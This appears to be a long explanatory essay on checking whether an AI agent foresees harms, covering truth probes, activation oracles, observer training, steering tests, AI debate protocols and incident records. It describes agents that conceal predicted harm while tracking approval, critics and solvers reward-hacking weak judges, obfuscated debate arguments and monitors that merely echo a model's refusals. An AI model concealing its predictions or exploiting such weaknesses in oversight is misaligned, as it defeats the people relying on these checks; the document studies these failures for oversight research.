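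Other things besides truth obey the negation rule. If the engineers would say "yes" to a question, they would not also say "no", so a direction that represents their opinion has a low loss too. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the problem in terms of salience, or how strongly a feature shows up in the activations. Subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions, and CCS implicitly assumes that the next most salient difference is knowledge.

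### Models with planted knowledge

To test whether a probe reads the truth or the model's answer, researchers need a model that represents the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models by fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. In the addition set, a model prompted with Bob's name learns to accept sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 25 = 66.

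The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model's answer matched the truth, and tested them on Bob's, where the two differed. Because they knew the true answers to Bob's prompts, they could tell whether a probe had learned to detect the truth or to predict the model's answer.

The probes had mostly found the truth. The best one recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between Bob's answers and correct ones. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it still recovered 75% on average, though only 40% on science questions. Probes on the middle layers generalized better than probes on the late ones. CCS did worse than probes trained with labels, recovering 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions and 15% when trained on everyone's questions together, which is closer to its intended use.

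This result is more encouraging than theory alone would suggest, since training on easy, honest cases could have produced a probe that tracks the model's output. But fine-tuning had taught these models to give the correct answer whenever they saw a particular name, and the engineers know of no comparable prompt that makes their agent report harms nobody else has foreseen.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word. The word appeared neither in the model's training data nor in its prompt, so the model had to infer it. The researchers could recover the word both by questioning the model and by analysing its activations. No training text states an unforeseen harm either, but a word that fits a set of hints is much easier to infer than an illness twelve years away.

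### Three ways to mislead a probe

Most tests of these methods use tidy data, which may make the results look too good. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) deliberately built untidy data. They tested methods that use no labels, including CCS. They also tested methods that learn from labels on an easy task, such as picking the larger of two numbers, and are then applied to a harder one. They used the 8 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, before any training as assistants.

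The first test added a salient feature unrelated to truth. Each maths problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the prompt said that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, probably because models represent agreement more strongly than punctuation or tense.

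The second example used real data, comments from the fact-checking site PolitiFact labeled for both accuracy and political stance. The two labels are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a comment was accurate, every method except one that combined many probes into one still sorted the comments by politics. An agent that has learned a great deal about what its engineers think presumably represents their opinion strongly, so a search for "treatment A causes illness" could easily find "the engineers would agree" instead.

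The second challenge was imbalance. Most water treatments are safe, just as most computer commands are harmless, so a method may have few or no bad examples to learn from. Canavan and colleagues had each method rank safe sequences of commands above malicious ones after training on data that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. With 99% or 100% safe data, only the probe trained on comparing numbers, which never used the commands for training, scored above 0.75 AUROC. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. Imbalance did not always hurt. On maths problems, CCS did about as well or better when every training solution was wrong, and much worse when every one was right.

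The third challenge was questions that have no answer the model could know. The researchers mixed maths solutions with political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would give extreme scores to the maths and middling ones to the politics. They measured how much of the spread in scores came from the maths; 50% would mean a method was equally confident about both. No method reached 60%. According to the researchers' summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, one method marked every liberal answer as correct. The town could have the same problem, because a probe might return 0.95 even if the chemistry reports don't contain enough to determine whether A is dangerous.

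The researchers tried to improve the results by combining many probes and by mixing the label-free search with labels from an easy task. Each helped sometimes, but no method did well on all three challenges. They warn especially about uses such as catching an AI that breaks the law in ways humans would not notice. Nobody has labels for such cases, so a method that scores well on ordinary maths problems could fail on them without anyone noticing until something goes badly wrong.

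### Checking the output probabilities first

Before training a probe, the engineers should look at the probabilities the agent assigns to its possible answers. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked small models whether conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the rest contained one change that made it invalid. A model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" every time, yet a linear probe on that model separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures absent from the probe's training.

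Most of this apparently hidden knowledge was in the model's output. The model computes one score for "YES" and another for "NO" and gives the answer with the higher score. "YES" scored higher on every question, but the margin tended to be larger when the conclusion was valid. The margin alone had an AUROC of 0.887, so the probe added only 0.076. Counting an answer as "YES" only when the margin exceeded a set threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe added only 0.008 to the AUROC.

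Villuri and colleagues compare the model's output scores with a linear probe to tell three situations apart. If the output scores rank the cases well but the answers are useless, the model is miscalibrated and a new threshold will fix it. If the probe ranks them well and the output scores don't, the model has computed something that its answer doesn't reflect. If neither ranks them well, there is nothing for a linear probe to find. The third situation arose when the smallest model had to follow four to six moves through a grid. The output scores reached 0.54 and the probe 0.58, both close to guessing.

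They also found that probes can be less impressive than their accuracy suggests. When models wrote out their conclusions in full, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether the text was correct at least as well as probes did.

Even if the town's agent answers "both are safe", it may still assign a higher probability to "unsafe" for A than for B, and the engineers could find that out without examining the model's internals. The finding may not carry over to the town's agent, because the models tested were small, the puzzles were artificial, and nobody had trained the models to hide anything.

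Training an agent to agree with its engineers could remove its prediction of the illness from its output probabilities but leave it in earlier layers. A probe of those layers would then provide more information beyond the output probabilities than it would without this training.

### Judging the harm or planning the refusal

A probe aimed at harm can also pick up the model's own decision. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, studied monitors that read a model's activations to flag harmful requests. They compared 38 such readers on 15 open models. Some read the activations at the end of the user's request, and others read them just before the reply begins. They treat each monitor's score as a mixture:

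score = a × judgement + b × plan + noise

The judgement reflects how harmful the request is, and the plan is the model's tendency to refuse it. If the monitor's output depends mostly on the plan, it repeats the model's decision and can't serve as a check on it.

On ordinary data the two are hard to separate, because models refuse most harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues therefore took pairs of models, A and B, and looked only at requests that exactly one of them refused. Let π_AB be the probability that A's monitor scores a request A refused above one A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Then

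Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both monitors judge only the request and give identical scores, Π is 0. Every request that A refused is one that B answered, so if A's monitor ranks refused requests above answered ones 70% of the time, B's does so 30% of the time. If each monitor's scores follow its own model's decisions, both monitors do well and Π is positive. For a published monitor called Latent Guard, Π was 0.04 at the end of the request and 0.23 just before the reply. Using the model's own probability of starting with a refusal as the score gave a Π of 0.45.

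The researchers then tested detection on 2,248 requests reworded to disguise harmful ones or make harmless ones sound alarming. The models refused about 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor to raise the same number of false alarms. Latent Guard caught 23% of harmful requests when applied at the end of the request and 44% when applied just before the reply. Of the 38 readers, only those that followed the model's decision clearly beat its refusals.

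Even that gain was partly an artefact of how the researchers counted refusals. They searched for stock phrases, which misses polite refusals worded differently. A check of 135 replies to harmful requests that the search had counted as answers found that only 13 gave harmful help. The monitors that followed the model's decision also missed harmful requests that the model failed to refuse. One model answered a request about fabricating invoices that was presented as fraud prevention, and none of the monitors shown for that example raised an alarm.

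People could recognise the harm in these requests, so the study doesn't test foresight. But it does show how the engineers could misread a probe. If a probe gives a high reading whenever the agent avoids a treatment, it may be detecting the avoidance rather than a prediction of illness. The engineers can't simply copy the test with two agents, because harm-averse agents might choose differently precisely when they predict different amounts of illness.

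### Asking questions about the activations

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and the engineers don't know which illness to train it for. An activation oracle is more flexible because it is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples and tested them on models with planted secrets. The oracle identified a model's hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It identified the secret word a model was hinting at 21% of the time, compared with 4%.

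Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often give wrong answers and will answer even with little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, list made-up and vague answers among the main problems, and their improved training made the oracles only slightly more capable. They also note that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations. In the town example, an oracle could recover the chemistry reports and work out the illness itself, and the engineers would again credit the agent with a prediction it had not made.

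An oracle's failure to report a predicted harm is also weak evidence that the model predicted none. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what the activations contain from what the oracle can put into words. The engineers can't rely on an oracle's stated confidence either. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) describes models whose activations indicate whether an answer is right but whose written confidence gives almost no indication of it, and finds the same problem in some oracles.

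*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes a different route and trains the model to answer questions about itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, the observer, which shares the assistant's weights but answers separately. They trained it on questions such as what the assistant would do with a given prompt, and took the correct answers from the assistant's actual responses. On five kinds of test, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on code, the methods had these average AUROCs:

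| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant trained for honesty | 0.864 |
| Outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Follow-up question to the assistant | 0.776 |

Access to the weights seems to matter, since two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. Training the observer also made the assistant itself easier to question, and the score on follow-up questions rose to 0.892. But these results come from one model, the cheating test has only 40 cases, and the observer scored 0.823 when it reasoned before answering, about the same as an outside monitor.

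The training rewards answers that researchers can check against behaviour. If an assistant predicts illness but doesn't say so, there is no behaviour to check the observer's answer against. The observer might therefore describe what such an assistant would usually do instead of reading its internal state. The researchers raise this possibility.

The engineers may be able to get around this by asking the observer what change to the chemistry reports would make the agent switch treatments. If the observer named the by-product, they could delete it from the reports and run the choice again. This would test the observer's answer without the engineers having to know beforehand that the by-product was dangerous. The study doesn't measure how accurate such open-ended answers are. It also advises against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade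 them.

### Whether the prediction drives the choice

Even if a probe shows convincingly that the agent predicts the illness, the agent may choose on other grounds. A harm-averse agent and an approval-tracking one can both predict that A is dangerous, so finding the prediction barely helps to tell them apart (the likelihood ratio is about 1). Engineers can still use the prediction in place of the agent's stated forecast and compare it with the agent's choices, even if they don't trust what the agent writes.

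They can also test the connection directly by changing the prediction and watching the choice. Let v be the direction that the probe found for "treatment A causes illness". While the agent is deciding, the engineers add a small multiple of v to its activations, then run the decision again and subtract the same amount. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *MechELK*, use a formula of this kind:

effect = [Pr(answer | h + εv) − Pr(answer | h − εv)] / 2ε

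Here ε is the size of the change. Park and colleagues measure the probability of the correct answer. The engineers don't know which answer is correct, but they can still measure the probability that the agent picks B.

Suppose that with ε = 1 the agent picks B 96% of the time when evaluators strengthen the prediction of illness and 56% of the time when they weaken it. The effect is (0.96 − 0.56)/2 = 0.20. They repeat the test with a direction for "the engineers disapprove of A" and get 91% and 89%, an effect of 0.01. These results indicate that the agent is responding to the predicted illness. An agent that tracks approval should show a large effect for disapproval and a small one for illness.

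A related method, activation patching, replaces the activations at one layer with those from another run. The engineers could take the replacements from a run in which the reports describe a harmless version of A. If the agent then stops preferring B, that layer carried information that affected the choice.

Two things can spoil the test. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the agent, so the engineers need to compare v with random directions of the same length and check that unrelated decisions stay the same. The agent's predictions of illness and disapproval may also be linked. If the agent expects the engineers to find out about the illness, weakening its prediction of illness will also weaken its prediction of disapproval, and even an approval-tracking agent will change its choice. The engineers should hold the disapproval reading fixed while they change the illness reading.

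The worst mistake is to confuse a prediction with a decision. Mishra and colleagues cite work by Arditi and others, who found a direction whose removal stops models from refusing. This shows a causal effect on refusal, which is a decision. A direction that means "pick B" would also pass the engineers' test, so they can check whether v also changes the agent's forecast of illness, and whether a similar direction affects decisions about something else, such as food packaging. Intervening in early layers should also help, because in Mishra and colleagues' models, readings taken before the reply tracked the decision only from about 40% to 50% of the way through the layers.

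If, to use invented figures, a clear effect appeared in 75% of harm-averse agents and 15% of approval-tracking ones, finding it would favour harm-aversion by a likelihood ratio of 5. Repeating the test on more treatments with the same v would add less evidence than it seems to, because a mistake about what v means would affect every result.

### Facts that people already know

That mistake is hard to rule out. Mallen and colleagues could check their probes because they knew the right answers, and so could everyone who tested on maths problems, malicious commands or planted words. The engineers can validate a probe for harm on lead, arsenic and familiar by-products. In all these cases, a probe that tracks whether the agent predicts harm would give the same reading as one that tracks only whether it predicts a kind of harm that people have described. The readings may differ for treatment A.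 The second kind of probe would then read low, and the engineers could not tell whether the agent had foreseen no harm or had foreseen a harm that the probe misses. Changing the activations along the wrong direction wouldn't help, since it would leave the agent's real prediction unchanged.

Researchers could narrow the gap by fine-tuning an agent on invented chemistry that implies an illness but never states it. They would then train a probe only on familiar poisonings and test whether it detects the new one. None of the studies above did this. Even if it worked, engineers would have to assume that predictions based on undiscovered science look the same inside the agent as predictions based on invented science.

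## Using AI assistance to show people a harm they would miss

The engineers would not need to read the agent's activations if an AI system could explain the danger to them. People often recognise a problem they would never have found on their own. A chess player can overlook a winning move but understand it as soon as someone points it out. If the engineers recognise the harm in treatment A once it is explained, they can change their label from "equally safe" to "harmful" and score a choice they couldn't score before.

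Barnes and Christiano argue in *Debate update* (2020) that if a model knows a plan will have consequences people would dislike, supervisors who knew everything the model knows would foresee them too, and could train the model to avoid such plans.

Assistance can help only with harms that people would recognise after an explanation, which rules out the paperclip advertisement.

### From a critique to one checkable fact

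Suppose the engineers have a safety assessment showing that both treatments meet every standard. They see test results for water leaving the plant, and nothing looks wrong. (The chemistry that follows is invented.)

The simplest form of help is a critique. A second AI system reads the assessment and writes that treatment A keeps reacting with plant matter inside the pipes and forms a compound that nobody has tested for. The engineers had no reason to look for this compound before, but now they can test the tap water for it. If they find it, they know the critic did not make it up, though they still have to work out whether it will make anyone ill.

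In a debate, another AI system defends treatment A by replying that the compound breaks down within a day. The critic answers that this figure was measured in a laboratory at 20 °C, and that the compound lasts for weeks in pipes at 8 °C. The engineers read both sides and pick a winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

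Decomposition narrows the dispute further. The critic splits its case into smaller claims that together imply the conclusion:

1. The compound forms in the pipes.
2. It reaches the taps before it breaks down.
3. People absorb it when they drink.
4. Twelve years of exposure at this dose damages the liver.

The defender disputes the second claim, so the critic splits it again, into "the compound lasts at least ten days at 8 °C" and "water reaches every tap within ten days". The defender disputes the travel time, and an engineer looks it up in the flow records. She checks only that number and accepts the other claims because the defender, who was trying to win, did not dispute them.

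*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from programming, in which a dispute over a large code change narrows to which version of a library is running. In theory, a debate like this can settle questions far too large for the judge to check in full, if both debaters play perfectly.

### What happened when people and models judged debates

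Many early experiments tested reading comprehension, with debaters who could read a story that the judge couldn't. According to the history in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. Studies in 2023 and 2024 found that debate helped when the debaters had a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit when both had the same information. The town's engineers are in the second situation, because they can read all the chemistry reports and lack only the agent's ability to interpret them.

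In Carro and colleagues' own experiments, 507 people judged claims about ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft, in which they were not experts. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite answers, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. In a comparison condition, the judge questioned a single copy, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. AI models also acted as judges and read the same kind of debate.

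| Judge | Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Debate clearly helped people, but it left them only a little more accurate than a coin toss. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. More confident people were more reliable, but even those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were wrong a quarter of the time. Debate could also lower models' accuracy. The drop was large for Gemma, a small model, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance.

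Discussing the debate did not help people further, and it sometimes misled models. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that was alone in holding the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for a judge that was alone in holding the wrong answer. In panels of different models, lone judges abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones.

People did better on contested claims about COVID-19. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while model judges prompted to take on human personas and beliefs reached 78.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) documents that people are harder to help when they have already seen an answer from an AI system they know is usually right. The engineers would face this difficulty if the agent had already told them both treatments were safe.

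*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution. Those judges also checked solutions less often after seeing the critic's opinion, and tended to summarise it instead of testing it. One critique gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

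The engineers can probably use a critic that knows more chemistry than they do, but they would have to take the water sample themselves. If they simply believed the critic, they would be no better off than with a single adviser.

Training increases the risk of misleading help. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one Gemini model both to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. The model reached 77.3% when trained on the correct answers, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy.

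In preliminary runs, though, the critic learned to write longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but left the critic less room to explain subtle points. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. A critic rewarded for alarming the engineers could likewise learn to alarm them about treatment B.

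People can also help the agent without judging its answer. An engineer who knows nothing about the compound can still ask, "Have you considered effects that take years?" Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* by having a small model comment on a larger one's answers to hard science questions. Alone, the larger model got at least one of four attempts right on 74.7% of questions. This rose to 80.3% when the researchers reused the most helpful comments and fell to 68.2% with the most harmful ones. The researchers needed the correct answers, which the engineers don't have, both to identify those comments and to train their model only on comments that led to a correct answer.

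### Whether the critic found the real error

A critic can lead people to the correct label for the wrong reason. Suppose it convinces the engineers that treatment A is harmful because it dissolves lead from the pipes. They would label the treatment correctly, but the town might then replace its lead pipes, go ahead with treatment A and still expose everyone to the compound that makes it harmful.

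Researchers can detect this only if they know the real error. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five datasets of long answers in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts either confirmed that an answer was correct or marked its errors. The paper then tests whether models can recognize the flawed answers and identify the errors in them.

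On the medical answers, the best model scored 0.94 out of 1 at separating correct answers from flawed ones, and it identified the error experts had found in 80% of the flawed answers. A single clinician scored 0.55 and identified the error in 34%. On graduate-level science, the best model scored 0.80 and found the first error 69% of the time. The hardest set contained arguments about computer programs that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, and human experts did so in 26%. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

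A similar dataset for harm could use old safety assessments of products that later proved dangerous, with specialists marking the step where each assessment went wrong. None of the five datasets is like this. Testers would also need assessments of products that proved safe, to count how often a critic wrongly reports a danger.

### Why forecasts are harder to argue for than proofs

A critic can show that a program is faulty by giving one input that produces the wrong output, or that a proof fails by identifying one step that doesn't follow. People can check either straight away. But a forecast that someone will become ill in twelve years seldom rests on a single decisive fact that a critic could point to.

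Barnes and Christiano distinguish two ways of knowing something: reasoning step by step and generalising from many examples. Debate is designed for the first. An expert who has seen thousands of cases may be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line.

Suppose the agent starts with odds of 1 to 50 that treatment A causes the illness. It then finds 1,000 independent cues in the chemistry reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.005. Together they multiply the odds by 1.005¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 147, which makes the illness about 75% likely. Any ten of them multiply the odds by only 1.05. No engineer can tell a ratio of 1.005 from a ratio of 1, and if she treats every cue as worthless, she has no reason to raise the odds above 1 to 50. Some of the cues may also be patterns that chemists have no name for.

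An earlier, longer version of Recchia and colleagues' study, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), warns that as questions get harder, judges may rely more on shortcuts such as favouring what they already believe or what reads smoothly. Both shortcuts would make judges more likely to choose "equally safe".

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even to an argument laid out step by step. Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions under increasingly strict rules. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can find.

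For example, a dishonest defender of treatment A might list 200 compounds that could form in the pipes and claim that each one is harmless. The critic can predict from the overall pattern of evidence that something in the water will make people ill, but it can't identify which compound is responsible. A random guess has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. The engineers see a long argument in which every step they check holds up, and an honest argument that treatment B is safe could look the same to them.

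Such arguments are not hard to construct. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It then argues for that claim in the same way, and so on, until it is either defending something true or has collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

Barnes and Christiano also give a mathematical example. A computer can quickly prove that a certain 617-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factor below some value X and none above it. One of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to fool a judge, because the two sides' arguments look different, but they could find no such difference in their physics debates.

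Under standard debate rules, a debater who cannot find a flaw in the opponent's argument loses. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that a dishonest debater can therefore force a draw by obfuscating.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, states an answer and splits it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each claim is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and splits that claim in turn. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim. In each earlier round, the prover's reward is

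reward = w × s × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim, and v is 1 if the claim comes out true when its parts are drawn at random from the estimator's new probabilities, and 0 otherwise. The prover sets s to 1 if it rates p as too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. The weight w grows each round. In the last round, the person's verdict replaces v. The estimator receives the negative of the prover's total.

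Suppose an honest prover states that treatment A is worse, and the estimator wrongly gives this a probability of 0.2. If the estimator then gives the supporting claims probabilities that imply 0.9, it has contradicted itself, and the prover earns 0.7w on average. If the estimator stays consistent by giving false probabilities for the supporting claims too, the prover leads it to a claim about the water's travel time, which can be checked against flow records. The estimator gives this claim a probability of 0.2, the records show that it is true, and the prover earns 0.8w. Because w has grown by then, this gain outweighs the prover's earlier losses.

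Suppose a dishonest prover argues that treatment A is safe because each of its 200 compounds is harmless. The estimator can assign a low probability to "treatment A is safe" and 99.5% to each compound being harmless. These probabilities are consistent if exactly one compound is dangerous and nobody knows which. The prover cannot tell which estimates are wrong, so on average it gains almost nothing by challenging them.

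The guarantee depends on several assumptions. One is that the prover can correctly answer every smaller claim that its argument uses. Another is stability, which means that small errors about the parts must not overturn the whole:

Pr(conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

where ε is the largest probability that any one part is wrong, and a smaller ρ means a sturdier argument. The original 2025 definition contained an error that invalidated the main theorem, and the July 2026 revision corrects it.

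Brown-Cohen and colleagues use drug studies as an example. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, which gives ρ = 4. By the same calculation, if only 51% of the cues in the chemistry reports point to illness, then ρ = 51. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. Three rounds would therefore take about 64 debates for the drug and 133,000 for the cues.

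An argument that needs all 200 compounds to be harmless has ρ = 200, even when it is true. The protocol rejects such arguments because it can't distinguish honest ones from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety. In the town, rejection errs on the side of safety only if the engineers ask the prover to show that treatment A is safe. If they ask it to show that A is dangerous, and the protocol rejects a true but unstable argument, they will use A even though it is dangerous.

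The two assumptions also have to hold on almost every question. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, the theorem guarantees that a prover at equilibrium is right at least 95% of the time only if each assumption fails on at most 1 question in 25,600.

Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem. She said that the method still excludes arguments in which every step must be right, and that a model may know things that it cannot support with any argument people can understand. Irving agreed, and said in the same discussion that the method needs an estimator about as capable as the prover and that systematic human bias can break it. For example, if the engineers always dismiss effects that take years, the final judgement will be wrong however well the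 debate goes.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the first attempt to train language models with this protocol. The experiment used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long texts. The estimator's probabilities did not reliably improve, and the prover's behaviour barely changed. In one sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the theory. The models were small, the debates were shallow, and the experiment did not test obfuscation itself.

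Even a working protocol would solve only part of the town's problem. According to its summary, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also requires good human input and guarantees that training explores enough strategies. It limits its overall claim to low-stakes contexts, which would not include a whole town's drinking water over twelve years.

### Scoring the earlier choice

If the assistance succeeds, the engineers can judge treatment A correctly and then grade the choice the agent made before anyone explained the danger. A correct choice would again favour harm-aversion over approval-tracking by a likelihood ratio of 1.8.

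That figure assumes the new label is certainly right. If the engineers, with help, correctly identify the worse treatment with probability a, a harm-averse agent that picks the safer one 90% of the time agrees with their label with probability 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a). An approval-tracking agent that picks at random agrees half the time.

| Accuracy of assisted engineers | Likelihood ratio for one match | For ten independent matches |
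|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 1.12 | About 3 |
| 90% | 1.64 | About 141 |
| 100% | 1.8 | About 357 |

The first row uses the accuracy that people reached after debate in Carro and colleagues' experiment. At that accuracy, ten matches would barely change a sceptic's mind.

The agent also has to choose without expecting the engineers to get help, since an approval-tracking agent would avoid treatment A too if it foresaw the critique. The critic should be a separate system, because an agent that conceals the illness could conceal it again when asked for a critique. Using a different model reduces this risk, although different models often miss the same things.

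These labels cover only harms that someone managed to explain, so they are not a representative sample. An agent that avoids whatever well-assisted engineers would condemn gets all of these cases right, much as a human simulator can imitate the best-taught observer. The results don't show how the agent would act when a harm can be predicted only from a thousand weak cues or an argument too long to check. To run a version of the graded test, the engineers can sort the labelled cases by how much help each one took, from a single critique to several rounds of debate. They should distrust an agent that predicts all of the harms but avoids only those that were easy to explain.

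## Records from deployed systems and models that recognise tests

Once the agent is advising hundreds of towns, its ordinary work also produces evidence. It makes thousands of real choices that affect people's drinking water. If it often chose badly, somebody ought to notice without the engineers having to invent a test.

### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are two of the best-known public records of harm involving AI. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the Database lists alleged harms and near harms in which an AI system "is implicated", while the Monitor lists harms that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led to, directly or indirectly. Both therefore depend on someone connecting the harm to an AI system. If residents fall ill twelve years after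 the agent picks treatment A, someone has to notice the extra illness, trace it to the water and find out that an AI agent chose the treatment. Neither record will include the case if doctors blame age or diet.

Both collections also rely heavily on news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, notes that such databases miss unreported cases and over-represent large English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a reportable event, so the records probably under-count them. The illness from treatment A would also build up slowly.

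Even a complete list of harms would not give engineers a rate of harm, because they would also need the total number of decisions that AI systems made. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 records of failures and weaknesses in AI agents and similar systems. In 336 of these, a generative AI system took the action itself, and 81 of the 336 (24%) involved real harm. Across the whole registry, 179 of the 202 records of attacks and accidents involved real harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records in which researchers reported or demonstrated a weakness. The percentage of records that involve real harm therefore mostly reflects how many records of each kind the registry contains, rather than how often agents do harm.

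Ecologists can estimate how many fish they missed by comparing two independent surveys. If both catch mostly the same fish, few others are left. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate reports, but they warn that the duplicates cannot be used to estimate how many events nobody found, because their sources overlap and are not random samples. Even perfect surveys of this kind would miss an untraced harm, because it has no chance of appearing in any source.

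Companies that run AI systems can supply better denominators, since a full log would show exactly how many decisions an agent had made, though not how many of them did harm. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends using these companies' audit data and their logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. Developers also publish some cases voluntarily. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour over the previous six months.

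### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent has made 300,000 decisions and nobody has reported any harm. Let p be the chance that a decision does harm, and n the number of decisions. If the decisions are independent and people notice every harm, the probability of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

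(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If an agent makes 300,000 decisions without doing harm, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that its rate of harm is below 3/300,000, or 1 in 100,000. That may still be too high for a widely used system, since an agent that made a million decisions a day could do harm ten times a day at that rate.

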